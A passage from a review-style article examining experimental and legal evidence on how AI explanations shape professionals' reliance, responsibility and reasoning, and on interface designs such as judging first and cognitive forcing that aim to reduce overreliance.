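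Bauer's real-estate experts may have been learning. The researchers had trained the AI on 4,975 real listings, so its output could have reflected a link between Green voters and prices that the experts didn't know about. Forgetting the source of an idea is often harmless, but it matters when the source turns out to be unreliable. If the hospital withdraws the software because of a fault, a psychiatrist who mistakes the software's ideas for her own has no reason to reconsider them.

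One way to test whether someone has learned a reason or only borrowed it is to see what she can do with it in new cases, without the software. Suppose psychiatrists have read several explanations that recommend mirtazapine because the patient has lost weight. They then treat some patients who lost weight because depression took away their appetite, and others who lost it by dieting. Before reading the explanations, they prescribed mirtazapine to 40% of each group.

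A psychiatrist who has learned why weight loss matters might now prescribe mirtazapine to 60% of the patients with poor appetite and still to 40% of the dieters. If she has only learned to associate weight loss with the drug, she might prescribe it to 60% of both groups. If she used the reason only while it was on the screen, both figures would return to 40%.

Bauer's participants showed versions of the last two patterns. The investors dropped the AI's view of agreeableness as soon as the bars disappeared. The real-estate experts kept what they had seen about Green voters but applied it to Chemnitz, where it didn't hold. They may still have understood it, since an expert who knows little about Chemnitz might reasonably guess that Green districts are expensive there too. But the result shows that continuing to use a reason isn't enough to count as having learned it.

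Another test is to discredit the reason by telling the psychiatrist that her patient was dieting. If she keeps the prescription, she may have had other good reasons from the start. Researchers would therefore need to give the same correction to psychiatrists who never saw the explanation, and compare how much the two groups change their minds.

None of the experiments on ownership described here tested clinicians, lawyers, auditors or officials in this way. In a direct test, auditors could review the accounts of a company that software has rated as high risk, with a sudden rise in sales just before the end of the year given as the reason. Some auditors would get the rating and the reason, some the rating alone, and some the same reason from a senior colleague. Later, without the software, they would all assess a toy shop whose sales rise every December. An auditor who had understood the reason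 would see that the rise is normal for a toy shop, while one who had only absorbed the pattern might rate the shop as risky. The researchers could then ask each auditor where their idea about year-end sales came from.

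## Giving reasons to others and feeling responsible

Many professionals have to put their reasons in writing. A doctor's notes should let the next doctor see why the patient is taking a drug. US audit standards call for a file that an experienced auditor with no connection to the job could follow. The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a rejected loan applicant to the specific reasons for the refusal. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions.

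A duty to give reasons can improve the decision itself, since a person who has to write down a reason may discover that she doesn't have a good one. She may never discover this if software supplies the reason for her.

Suppose the psychiatrist has doubts about the paragraph recommending mirtazapine and slightly prefers sertraline, another antidepressant. Her note is nearly written if she prescribes mirtazapine, but for sertraline she would have to write one herself, and she may feel obliged to explain why she went against a recommendation stored in the hospital's system. With a weak preference and a full waiting room, she might well choose mirtazapine. If the patient then does badly, she can show a reviewer a reasonable argument for her choice.

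So the paragraph can save her effort and protect her even if it never convinced her. Unlike the few data science students who echoed an AI's rationale without much thought, she knows that the reason isn't hers.

### Professionals who have to defend their judgments

The evidence on whether professionals use AI explanations this way is indirect. The studies of professionals below recorded whether participants used or trusted AI advice, but not how they defended their decisions afterwards.

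Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, observed radiologists in three departments of a large US hospital. The departments used AI tools to help diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and estimate children's bone age. The tools often disagreed with a radiologist's first judgment without giving any reasoning, which left the radiologists less certain. Only the lung cancer radiologists consistently worked the AI's results into their final judgments. They worked to relate each result to their own knowledge, which the researchers call interrogating the AI.

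A displayed reason might have helped the other two departments do the same. It might also have spared the lung cancer radiologists from interrogating the tool. The study can't distinguish these possibilities, because none of the tools gave reasons.

Radiologists' own accounts suggest that AI does not easily sway them. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists. About half agreed that they trusted the AI when it matched their own interpretation, but only two agreed that they trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression.

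An experiment with other radiologists suggests otherwise. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* reports that radiologists missed 2.7% of abnormalities on chest X-rays without AI, but between 20.7% and 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported no abnormality. The tools and tasks differed, so the two results don't strictly conflict. But a radiologist can sincerely say that she distrusts an AI that contradicts her and still let it change her mind.

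Auditors are a useful comparison because they often have to defend a figure to a client who disputes it. In *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, Commerford and Holman (2022) gave 98 audit managers a case about a client's reserve for insurance claims. A specialist at the audit firm had concluded that the reserve was $28 million too low, enough to matter to the audit, but the client's management disagreed.

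Some managers read that the specialist was a human valuation expert, and others read that it was the firm's AI system. The specialist's memo either outlined the methods and assumptions briefly or described them precisely. The managers then proposed an adjustment to the client's accounts, and the researchers interpreted a larger adjustment as more reliance on the specialist.

With the brief memo, managers proposed smaller adjustments when the evidence came from the AI than when it came from the human expert. The detailed memo increased reliance on the AI and reduced reliance on the expert, making the two about equal.

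Commerford and Holman conclude that auditors judge evidence by its source when they have little detail and on its merits when they have more. The convergence fits this account. Managers might also have liked a detailed memo from the AI because it gave them something to show the client, but that wouldn't explain why they relied less on the human expert when they had more detail.

The experiment can't show whether the extra reliance on the AI was wise, because the evidence was the same in every group and never clearly wrong. Commerford and Holman also cite research in which auditors scanned specialists' memos for the conclusion or failed to test the assumptions behind it. So a detailed explanation in an audit file doesn't prove that anyone checked it.

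### The legal assumption that visible reasons allow independent judgment

In the United States, whether a clinician can see the basis for a recommendation helps determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the software as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts clinical software that meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must work with medical information, such as patient records and treatment guidelines. It must support or offer recommendations to a health professional. Finally, it must be intended to let that professional "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that she doesn't rely mainly on them.

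FDA's current guidance on these conditions, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 29, 2026), recommends that developers explain in plain language how they built and tested the software and what data they used, so that a clinician can judge whether the results apply to her patients. The software should also show relevant facts about the individual patient and point out missing or unexpected data. These recommendations aren't binding, and developers can meet the condition in other ways.

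FDA considers automation bias worse when a decision is urgent, so software for time-critical decisions fails the condition. The guidance, transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), gives the example of software that predicts future heart problems from facts such as weight, smoking and blood pressure. FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against this software, but will regulate it if it predicts a problem within the next 24 hours. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, points out that the guidance still doesn't settle which decisions count as time-critical.

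The condition concerns what the software is meant to make possible. Some developers may need to test whether their design meets it, but the law doesn't require evidence that clinicians review the basis for the advice before following it.

The EU's AI Act makes a similar assumption. Article 13 requires high-risk AI systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Article 14 requires human oversight by people who are able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and disregard or override it.

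Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these articles would apply to uses such as credit scoring and decisions about public benefits from August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027. But in November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those dates to as late as December 2027 and August 2028.

The evidence supports the assumption when a professional can check the stated basis against something she knows or can look up, as with the nurse schedules or the highlighted routes through a maze. It gives much less support when the explanation is a plausible argument that she can't easily test, because such explanations have often made people more likely to accept wrong advice as well as right advice. Having enough time doesn't solve this problem, since explanations made wrong advice more damaging even for the medical students in Wuhan, who weren't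 handling emergencies. But none of the experiments above tested everything FDA recommends, and a clear statement that the software had performed badly on similar patients might help more than a paragraph defending one prescription.

### The legal risk of disagreeing with AI

A doctor who reviews the basis for an AI recommendation and rejects it may increase her legal risk. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), published by Axios on November 23, describes research with mock juries. In the main study, published in *NEJM AI* in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked members of the public to judge invented malpractice cases.

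In one case, a radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and 652 people decided whether he had met his duty of care. In the other, a radiologist had missed lung cancer, and 682 people decided. The researchers randomly varied what participants read about an AI. This table, based on figures in AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, shows how often they sided with the patient:

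| What participants read | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found it, but half its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Disagreeing with a correct AI clearly hurt the radiologist, but sharing its mistake had no detectable effect unless participants learned the AI's error rate. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein says that people often assume AI gets everything right. That would explain why participants were much more lenient in the brain bleed case after learning that half the AI's alarms were false, but not why the same information made little difference in the cancer case.

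These verdicts could encourage radiologists to order unnecessary tests. Let p be the chance that a patient has the condition, q the chance that the radiologist loses a lawsuit if she misses it, L what losing costs her, and C what ordering another scan costs her. If she cares only about her own costs, she orders the scan when

p × q × L > C.

The scan therefore becomes worthwhile for her once p exceeds C / (qL). If the AI's alarm raises q from 56.3% to 72.9%, this threshold falls by 23%. A radiologist who would otherwise order another scan at a 2% chance of a bleed would now order one at about 1.5%, even if she considers the alarm worthless as evidence. This calculation only illustrates the incentive, because radiologists also care about their patients and most malpractice cases settle before a jury hears them.

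How radiologists use AI also affects how people judge them. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a later experiment in which 282 mock jurors considered the same missed brain bleed. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in his duty of care when he read the scan only after seeing the AI's alarm, compared with 53% when he had also read it beforehand. He reached the same wrong conclusion both times, but the earlier reading may have made it look more like a considered judgment.

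Mock jurors aren't the only people who think better of a doctor when an AI agreed with her. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, put a case to 248 German physicians as well as to members of the public in Germany and the United States. A patient with ovarian cancer came to harm after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI's advice about her chemotherapy dose. The advice was either standard care or an unusual dose. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7:

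| Who judged | Accepted standard advice | Rejected standard advice | Accepted unusual advice | Rejected unusual advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults | 5.45 | 4.74 | 5.16 | 5.03 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.73 | 4.80 | 4.94 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.31 | 6.07 | 5.79 |

All three groups thought it more reasonable to accept standard advice than to reject it. But a doctor who rejects standard advice also departs from standard care, so this comparison mixes the effects of both. A cleaner comparison is between doctors who gave the same dose, with and without the AI's support.

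German physicians rated an unusual dose at 6.07 when the AI had recommended it and 5.31 when the AI had recommended the standard one. The treatment and the harm were identical, so the AI's recommendation alone made the decision about three quarters of a point more defensible. Among US adults, the AI's support raised the rating by about 0.4 points for either dose. Among German adults, it raised the rating significantly only when the dose was standard.

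Tacconelli and colleagues set out to repeat *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), which had found a similar overall pattern among US adults. They also conclude that people consider accepting and rejecting unusual advice equally reasonable. However, their test would have counted differences of up to half a standard deviation as equivalent, or about 0.7 points for the physicians, so it could have missed a real preference for accepting such advice.

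Doctors may anticipate such judgments. *Radiologist burnout*, a review, notes that some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently with the images. In the chest X-ray experiment, when the AI was wrong, radiologists raised false alarms in 86.0% of the relevant cases if they believed its results would stay on file, compared with 80.5% if they believed the results would be deleted. The study was a small pilot, but a doctor who expects a reviewer to see the AI's opinion has an obvious reason to agree with it.

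*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the American Medical Association wants new laws to protect physicians when AI products harm patients despite proper use. The association worries, among other things, that a product may base a plausible recommendation on incomplete test results and that the physician may have no way to check it. The article also describes an Alabama lawsuit over a death involving a heart-screening tool, in which the developer escaped liability because its licence left the final decision to doctors. Such a clause can make doctors answerable for the decision without giving them the means to review it.

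None of these experiments varied whether the AI gave a reason. A persuasive explanation could make a doctor who rejected the AI's advice look more careless, since the patient's lawyer could read the explanation aloud in court. An explanation with an obvious mistake could help her defence. If she accepted wrong advice, the explanation might make her error more understandable, or it might show a jury which claim she failed to check. Researchers could test this by adding good and bad explanations to the same invented cases.

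### Owning the decision or handing it to the AI

A person can be legally responsible for a decision without feeling responsible for it. *Radiologist burnout* cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected radiologists to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, while another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. These figures measure opinions about liability and don't show whether radiologists feel responsible.

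An explanation could make professionals feel more responsible for their decisions. If the psychiatrist understands why the software recommends mirtazapine and agrees with the argument, she has decided for reasons she can defend. With black-box advice, she may feel she merely went along with a machine.

An AI explanation could make professionals feel less responsible for their decisions. When a psychiatrist reads a paragraph containing both the reasoning about a patient's symptoms and a conclusion, the software may seem to her to have already made the decision. She may then see her role as approving it. If she feels less responsible for the decision, she has less reason to check it.

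Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, using an online experiment with 200 participants, who didn't need professional expertise. Participants judged whether each of 12 used cars was worth more than $15,000, saw an AI's answer, and could then change their minds. About half also saw SHAP values for each car's features. The AI was originally right 98% of the time, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right on only half the cars in the experiment.

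On average, each participant changed a correct answer to a wrong one about once, and a wrong answer to a correct one about 0.6 times. Nobody learned whether their answers were right. Afterwards, participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent the AI was, and how responsible it was for the outcome.

The researchers analysed these ratings as mediators, the steps through which one thing affects another. Mediation is competitive when the direct effect and the effect through the mediators are in opposite directions. For example, a clear explanation could help the psychiatrist notice a false claim about her patient, but also make her trust the software more and overlook a different error as a result.

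The estimates below are on a standardised scale, where a positive number means more switches from a right answer to a wrong one. They describe the effect of finding the AI's reasoning clearer:

- direct effect: −0.255
- through trust in the AI's competence: 0.796 × 0.265 = 0.211
- through responsibility attributed to the AI: 0.664 × 0.327 = 0.217.

The harmful effects add up to 0.428, and the helpful direct effect reduces the total to 0.173. So participants who found the AI clearer made more harmful switches overall. But among participants who trusted the AI equally and held it equally responsible, those who found it clearer made fewer harmful switches.

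This fits the idea that explanations shift responsibility to the AI, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Matschak and colleagues randomised only whether participants saw explanations. They measured clarity, trust and responsibility, so people who differed in these ratings may also have differed in other ways. Someone who found the cars confusing, for example, might have relied on the AI more and also held it more responsible.

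Another problem is that participants rated the AI's responsibility after making all their decisions. Someone who had switched to its answer four times could fairly say that it was partly responsible for the result, so following the AI may have caused the rating, not the other way round. One survey question used "contribution" as another word for responsibility, which makes this more likely.

The randomised comparison is much less striking. Judging from the published correlations, people who saw explanations made about 0.3 more harmful switches over the 12 cars and rated the AI about 0.3 points more responsible on a seven-point scale. With 200 participants, either difference could easily be due to chance. The helpful direct effect is also fragile. It was barely statistically significant (p = .045), and without adjustment for trust and responsibility, people who found the AI clearer made more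 harmful switches.

Matschak and colleagues stress that they found no comparable pathways for useful switches. But the total association between clarity and useful switches was 0.174, almost the same as for harmful ones. People who were impressed by the AI seem to have followed it more, whether it was right or wrong, as in many of the experiments on acceptance.

A better test would directly change how responsible participants feel. Researchers could tell some participants that they will have to defend their answers to a panel and others that the AI's developer will be held responsible for mistakes, then show explanations to half of each group. If explanations cause harm by shifting responsibility, they should do less harm to people who expect to face the panel. The researchers should also ask participants how responsible they feel, not just how responsible they think the AI was.

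### Not wanting to know the reason

People may also limit what they have to answer for by avoiding the explanation. In Chan's lending experiment, participants made decisions about real $10,000 loans from a private US lender. When their bonuses depended on repayment, they sought out the AI's predictions but avoided the explanations, which could reveal that the AI penalised women or non-White borrowers.

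The avoidance faded when the explanations were presented as purely financial or when borrowers' demographics were hidden, so the effort of reading doesn't fully explain it. Chan describes the pattern as consistent with wilful ignorance. A loan officer who knows that the AI marked an applicant down for being a woman has to give up some profit or knowingly take part in discrimination. By not looking at the explanation, the officer can follow the same prediction with an easier conscience.

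This would be harder to sustain in a profession with a duty to give reasons. A lender must still give a refused applicant specific reasons, so a loan officer who avoided the AI's explanation would have to find them elsewhere. She might then write a respectable financial reason that had little to do with the prediction, and her refusal letter would look the same as one from an officer who had assessed the applicant's finances herself.

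People can also pass up explanations even when they aren't trying to avoid guilt. In a secondary experiment, Chan found that participants undervalued explanations even when these complemented their private information and would have improved their decisions. For instance, a loan officer may know that a borrower has just lost his job. An explanation can show her whether the AI has already taken this into account. She should lower her estimate of his chance of repaying if it hasn't, but not if it has. To see the value of the explanation, she has to think through both possibilities before she knows which is true, and Chan's participants failed to reason this way.

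### The sense of agency

Psychologists call the feeling of controlling an action and its consequences the "sense of agency." *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (Berberian et al., 2012) found that people supervising a simulated aircraft felt less agency as automation took over more of the task. In *Agency Modulates Interactions with Automation Technologies* (Le Goff et al., 2018), messages telling people what a similar system was about to do improved performance and made people more accepting of the system.

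If that result carries over to professional advice, a person could feel more in control and also be easier to persuade. It may not carry over, because a message announcing the next manoeuvre isn't a reason for it, and supervising an aircraft is quite different from choosing an antidepressant.

For *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza (2025) developed a questionnaire for clinicians and medical students who use diagnostic AI. Its 22 statements cover how far the system influenced them, whether the decisions felt like their own, and how responsible they felt. The paper describes a study in progress and reports no results. Every version of the AI explains its advice, so the study could compare ways of arguing for a diagnosis, but not explained advice with unexplained advice.

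Some of the statements would also be hard to respond to accurately. For one of them, clinicians have to judge whether they would have reached essentially the same decisions without the system. The psychiatrist may not know, especially if she had no firm preference before the recommendation appeared.

Clinicians also rate their agreement with a statement, meant to measure responsibility, that they are "prepared to justify and defend" their decisions to an outside reviewer. A psychiatrist who copied the software's paragraph to save time could strongly agree, because the paragraph gives her a defence. A colleague who worked out the prescription alone but struggles to explain her clinical intuition might agree less, although she did more of the deciding.

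## Designs that make professionals reason for themselves

Suppose the psychiatrist's hospital wants to keep its software but wants her to check the software's reasons before adopting them. The hospital could hide the advice until she has chosen a drug, make her stop and think before accepting it, or show her arguments for several drugs. It could also have the software comment on a reason she wrote herself, or stop showing explanations to some doctors.

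Any of these designs might help a clinician catch wrong advice or form her own reasons, but doing one doesn't guarantee the other. She can reject an absurd dose on sight with little reasoning, or reason independently and still choose the wrong drug. Researchers have mostly measured errors and accuracy, often with lay participants.

### Judging before seeing the advice

With this design, the psychiatrist reads the chart and enters a drug before the software shows its recommendation, and can then change her mind. This is meant to stop a well-fitting explanation from shaping how she reads the chart. The drawback is that she has to make an extra decision for every patient, even when the software is right.

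In their skin diagnosis experiments, Xu and colleagues varied when participants saw the AI's advice. Some diagnosed each photograph alone and then saw the advice. Others made their first diagnosis with the advice on the screen and reconsidered it after the advice disappeared.

Seeing the AI's advice first made no detectable difference to final accuracy. The two groups differed by about half a percentage point among lay people and two points among physicians. The evidence for an order effect comes from the share of "deferential" participants, who were never right when the AI was wrong. Seeing the advice first raised this share by an average of 8.4 points among lay people, but the increase wasn't significant after adjustment for other differences. The largest increase among physicians was 19.0 points, in those who saw written rationales. Each version of the experiment had only about 19 physicians,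 so this increase amounts to roughly four people.

Xu and colleagues state in their abstract that seeing the AI's advice first led to worse outcomes when the AI was wrong, and they recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis first. Committing first may be a sensible precaution, but these results support it only weakly. The groups also differed in whether they could see the advice when they made their final decision, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of seeing the advice first.

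Showing advice early could also help. A doctor who has settled on a common disease may dismiss a correct suggestion of a rare one that she might have considered earlier. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes physicians as frequently rejecting accurate AI suggestions in favour of their first impressions. The orthopaedists who rarely changed a diagnosis after seeing similar cases fit this pattern. But Xu's physicians did not do clearly better when they saw the advice first, which suggests that the effect is not strong.

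In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested the order of human and AI answers using an AI whose accuracy fell during the study. Their 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, but it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

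Judging first brought no overall benefit. In the last block, when all the advice was wrong, participants who had judged first were right 52.1% of the time, compared with 64.6% for the others. The published figures imply a standard error of about seven percentage points on that difference, so it could be due to chance, but there is no sign that judging first protected participants from wrong advice.

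The first answers of the participants who judged first stayed about equally accurate throughout, so they were abandoning correct answers. Their confidence in their first answers also fell, sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the AI's stated accuracy led physicians to question themselves instead of the AI. Only six of the 48 said afterwards that they had noticed the AI getting worse.

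This AI gave no reasons, so the experiment doesn't show whether a first judgment can withstand a persuasive argument. The medical students in Wuhan provide better evidence, because they had all stated their own beliefs first and explanations for wrong drugs still swayed them.

Participants in Xu's and Schlicker's studies gave diagnoses or classifications without giving reasons. A psychiatrist who enters only "sertraline" has chosen a drug but may not have worked out why she prefers it.

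### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing adds steps that interrupt a quick decision and make the person think, to counter people's tendency to save effort by accepting advice unchecked. Making a judgment before seeing the AI's advice is one form. Doctors used others, such as checklists and diagnostic time-outs, before they had AI advice, and results were mixed even then. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* describes a checklist that improved medical students' decisions in case scenarios, but also a study in which training students to use forcing strategies did not reduce their errors.

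Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested cognitive forcing with AI advice on 199 online participants. For each photograph of a meal, participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested replacements, giving the carbohydrate saving and flavour similarity for each. In a quarter of cases, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing something else.

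Some participants saw the advice and explanation immediately. Others had to click a button to see them, wait 30 seconds, or give their own answer first. The table shows which ingredient participants chose to replace when the AI was wrong:

| | No AI | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| The AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost by seeing wrong advice. The three forcing designs did not differ detectably.

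Across all the meals, however, people picked the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. The 19-point gain on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong would by itself have raised the total by almost five points. Since the total rose by only one, people must have done about five points worse when the AI was right. That is still better than general distrust, which would reduce acceptance of right and wrong advice equally.

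Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study rated the forcing designs as more complex on average (2.95 compared with 2.64 on a five-point scale). The differences in how much they trusted the AI or wanted to use the system again were small enough to be due to chance. The study is often cited for finding that people dislike forcing, but its stronger evidence is that people who liked and trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. That could simply mean that people who trust an AI more are more likely to follow its bad advice.

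Forcing may also help some people more than others. When the advice was wrong, the share of fully correct answers rose from 2% to 11% among participants who enjoy effortful thinking and from 3% to 6% among the rest, though the smaller rise could be chance. But both groups improved by similar amounts at picking the right ingredient, so the difference between them depends on the measure.

The AI's errors in this experiment were easy to see. Anyone who compared its list of ingredients with the photograph could notice, for example, that the list omitted the potatoes. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a less encouraging experiment, in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations. The cost-benefit account would predict this result if participants had no quick way to check the recommendations.

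Another approach is to leave out part of the explanation so that people have to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports two experiments on this, one with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and one with 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. In tasks like these, a full explanation can make the answer easy to check, so removing part of it may just make checking harder.

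Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tried asking questions instead. Their 214 online participants reviewed an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and another had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different. A third group did both, and a fourth answered no questions.

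Participants who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts. They did significantly better than those who considered alternative steps, but not detectably better than those who answered no questions. When the researchers adjusted for other differences, the order of the four groups' accuracy reversed. The raw results showed that people were more accurate on drafts without errors, and the adjusted analysis reversed that too. Accidentally coding right answers as wrong in the adjusted analysis would explain both reversals, but the paper doesn't settle whether this happened.

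Participants thought the questions about alternative steps were more helpful, although the group that got those questions had the worst results. Participants who looked for assumptions weren't reasoning entirely independently, because they chose from a list that GPT-4o had written.

### Arguments for more than one option

In 2023, Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which helps people generate and test hypotheses but leaves the decision to them. A psychiatrist choosing between mirtazapine and sertraline might see the evidence for and against each drug, with no recommendation. The design is meant to address one-sided explanations, which can fit every fact they mention while omitting the facts against them. Its drawbacks are that she has more to read and gets no ready answer when she is short of time.

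*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) summarises a test in which Ma and colleagues had people classify texts. The AI recommended an answer, listed features for and against each possible answer, or argued against the answer the person preferred. Each approach had advantages and disadvantages, and recommending an answer wasn't always the most effective.

Zhang and colleagues ran the other test with pilots. One version of the AI recommended an airport, while another displayed relevant information and highlighted constraints at nearby airports. The pilots accepted the second version more readily, and it caused less overreliance. Combining it with recommendations made their decisions faster. This is encouraging evidence from professionals, but the system helped them gather facts more than it gave them arguments for alternatives.

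*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) describes an experiment with 290 lay participants, who judged whether a theme was present and marked the words that supported their answer. Some worked without AI. The others received a recommendation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with a tool for exploring alternatives, or only the evidence and its uncertainty.

The researchers used signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two situations apart from which answer they lean towards. Let H be how often someone reports a theme that is present, and F how often she reports one that is absent. The function z converts each proportion into a position on the normal curve. Then

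d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)].

A higher d′ means she is better at telling the two situations apart. A negative c means she leans towards reporting a theme. Someone with H = 80% and F = 20% has a d′ of about 1.7 and a c of 0. Someone with H = 90% and F = 34% has nearly the same d′ but a c of about −0.4. If both situations are equally common, their accuracy is 80% and 78%, so comparing only accuracy would hide most of the difference between them.

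The paper's title suggests that the designs perform equally well but leave people with different biases. However, a bias towards reporting a theme differs from a bias towards accepting the AI's answer. The words participants marked may be more useful here, because researchers could examine them as simple statements of their reasons.

Fregosi and colleagues are testing a more adversarial version. Clinicians and medical students see two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive justification. One group gets both from a single system, and the other gets each from a different system. But everyone first completes five cases with only one recommendation each, so any later improvement in diagnostic accuracy could be due to practice.

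Showing professionals several options doesn't ensure that they compare them. When GPT-4 gave radiologists five ranked diagnoses with reasons, they mostly chose the top one even when it was wrong. An unranked display might work better. But a psychiatrist who sees one paragraph for mirtazapine and another for sertraline can still pick a drug and paste its paragraph into her notes instead of writing her own reasons.

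### Feedback on a reason the user wrote

Reicherts and colleagues tested a design in which the person writes out their reasoning and the AI comments on it. Their 21 participants chose investment funds for an imaginary, rather cautious 40-year-old, in a task the researchers had simplified to require less expert knowledge. Each participant used one assistant that recommended funds and another, ExtendAI, that asked for a written rationale and returned it with feedback inserted in bold.

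Suppose a participant wrote that she was buying two funds to spread the risk. ExtendAI might point out that both invest in the same industry. Writing a rationale could reveal gaps in her thinking before the AI responds, so this design is meant to counter the feeling of understanding that a fluent explanation can produce. Writing a rationale takes more effort than reading a recommendation, and the design does little for someone who doesn't know where to start.

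Participants found that ExtendAI fitted better with their own thinking, and it led to slightly better decisions. The recommendations gave them more new ideas and took less mental effort. Participants were evenly split on which they preferred overall.

A study of 21 people is useful for finding out how people work with a new design and what frustrates them, but it can't reliably measure modest benefits. Even though everyone tried both assistants, a study this size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 0.6 standard deviations. An even split in preferences is compatible with anywhere from about 30% to 70% of similar people preferring ExtendAI.

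The better decisions are hard to interpret too, because there is generally no objectively right portfolio. The researchers studied how people made decisions, what they thought of the assistants, and how the portfolios turned out, but not whether people could catch wrong advice.

The data science students who had to justify accepting an AI's suggestions accepted fewer flawed ones, which is some evidence on that. But they wrote their justifications after reading the suggestions, whereas ExtendAI's users wrote first.

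ExtendAI makes people produce a reason, but it could also make it harder to tell where the reason came from. If the psychiatrist rewrites the AI's comments in her own words, her note will mix her reasoning with the AI's, and she may later remember the AI's points as her own, as people did in the week-long memory experiment. The hospital could keep her first draft to show what she had thought of before the AI responded.

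### Withholding the explanation

Khanna and colleagues propose showing explanations only when they are likely to help. One rule would show them only when the AI is confident, and another would show them only to less skilled users. Under the second rule, if the psychiatrist had scored well on a test, she would see the recommendation for mirtazapine without the paragraph explaining it. This removes the argument that might mislead her, but it doesn't make her think harder.

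The researchers estimate that explaining only confident advice would raise accuracy by 4.4 percentage points compared with never explaining it, and that explaining advice only to less skilled students would raise it by 4.7. Explaining everything to everyone raised accuracy by 3.3 points. They did not test either selective rule, but calculated its benefit from the effects they had measured when students either always or never saw explanations.

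These estimates seem too high. The 4.7 points are the average gain among less skilled students, who made up half the sample. The other half would see no explanations and gain nothing, so the average gain across all students would be

0.5 × 4.7 = 2.35 points,

which is less than the 3.3 points from explaining everything. For this rule to do better, explanations would have to harm the more skilled half on average. Khanna and colleagues estimate a net loss of 0.7 points for skilled students who were unsure of themselves, but a net gain of 2.3 for skilled students who were confident. An appendix table gives a net loss of 2.0 points for the most accurate quarter of students, but the effects listed in the same table imply a small gain.

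The confidence rule has a similar problem. It would apply to 52% of cases, so a gain of 4.4 points in those cases would come to about 2.3 points overall. The AI's confidence was also a poor guide to its accuracy, since the AI was right 74.4% of the time when it was confident and 73.4% of the time overall. The threshold is unclear, because the paper describes it both as 85% confidence and as the 85th percentile of confidence, which would cover only about 15% of cases.

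A psychiatrist who knew that the software explained only its confident advice might take the mere presence of an explanation as a sign that the advice was right.

Even if selective explanation improved accuracy, professionals and the people affected by their decisions may be owed reasons in every case. Khanna and colleagues acknowledge that explanations help people audit decisions, appeal them and detect bias. A psychiatrist accountable for a prescription could reasonably object if the hospital hid the basis for the advice, especially if it did so because of her skill. A legal duty to give reasons also still applies when the software is unsure.

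The hospital could meet part of this objection by storing every explanation and letting the psychiatrist, her patient or an auditor see it only after she has decided and written her own reason. But if the recommendation, shown without its explanation, had influenced her, her written reason might leave out part of why she chose the drug.

### Catching errors and producing reasons

These are the outcomes the main studies measured:

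| Design | Catching wrong advice | Producing one's own reasons |
|---|---|---|
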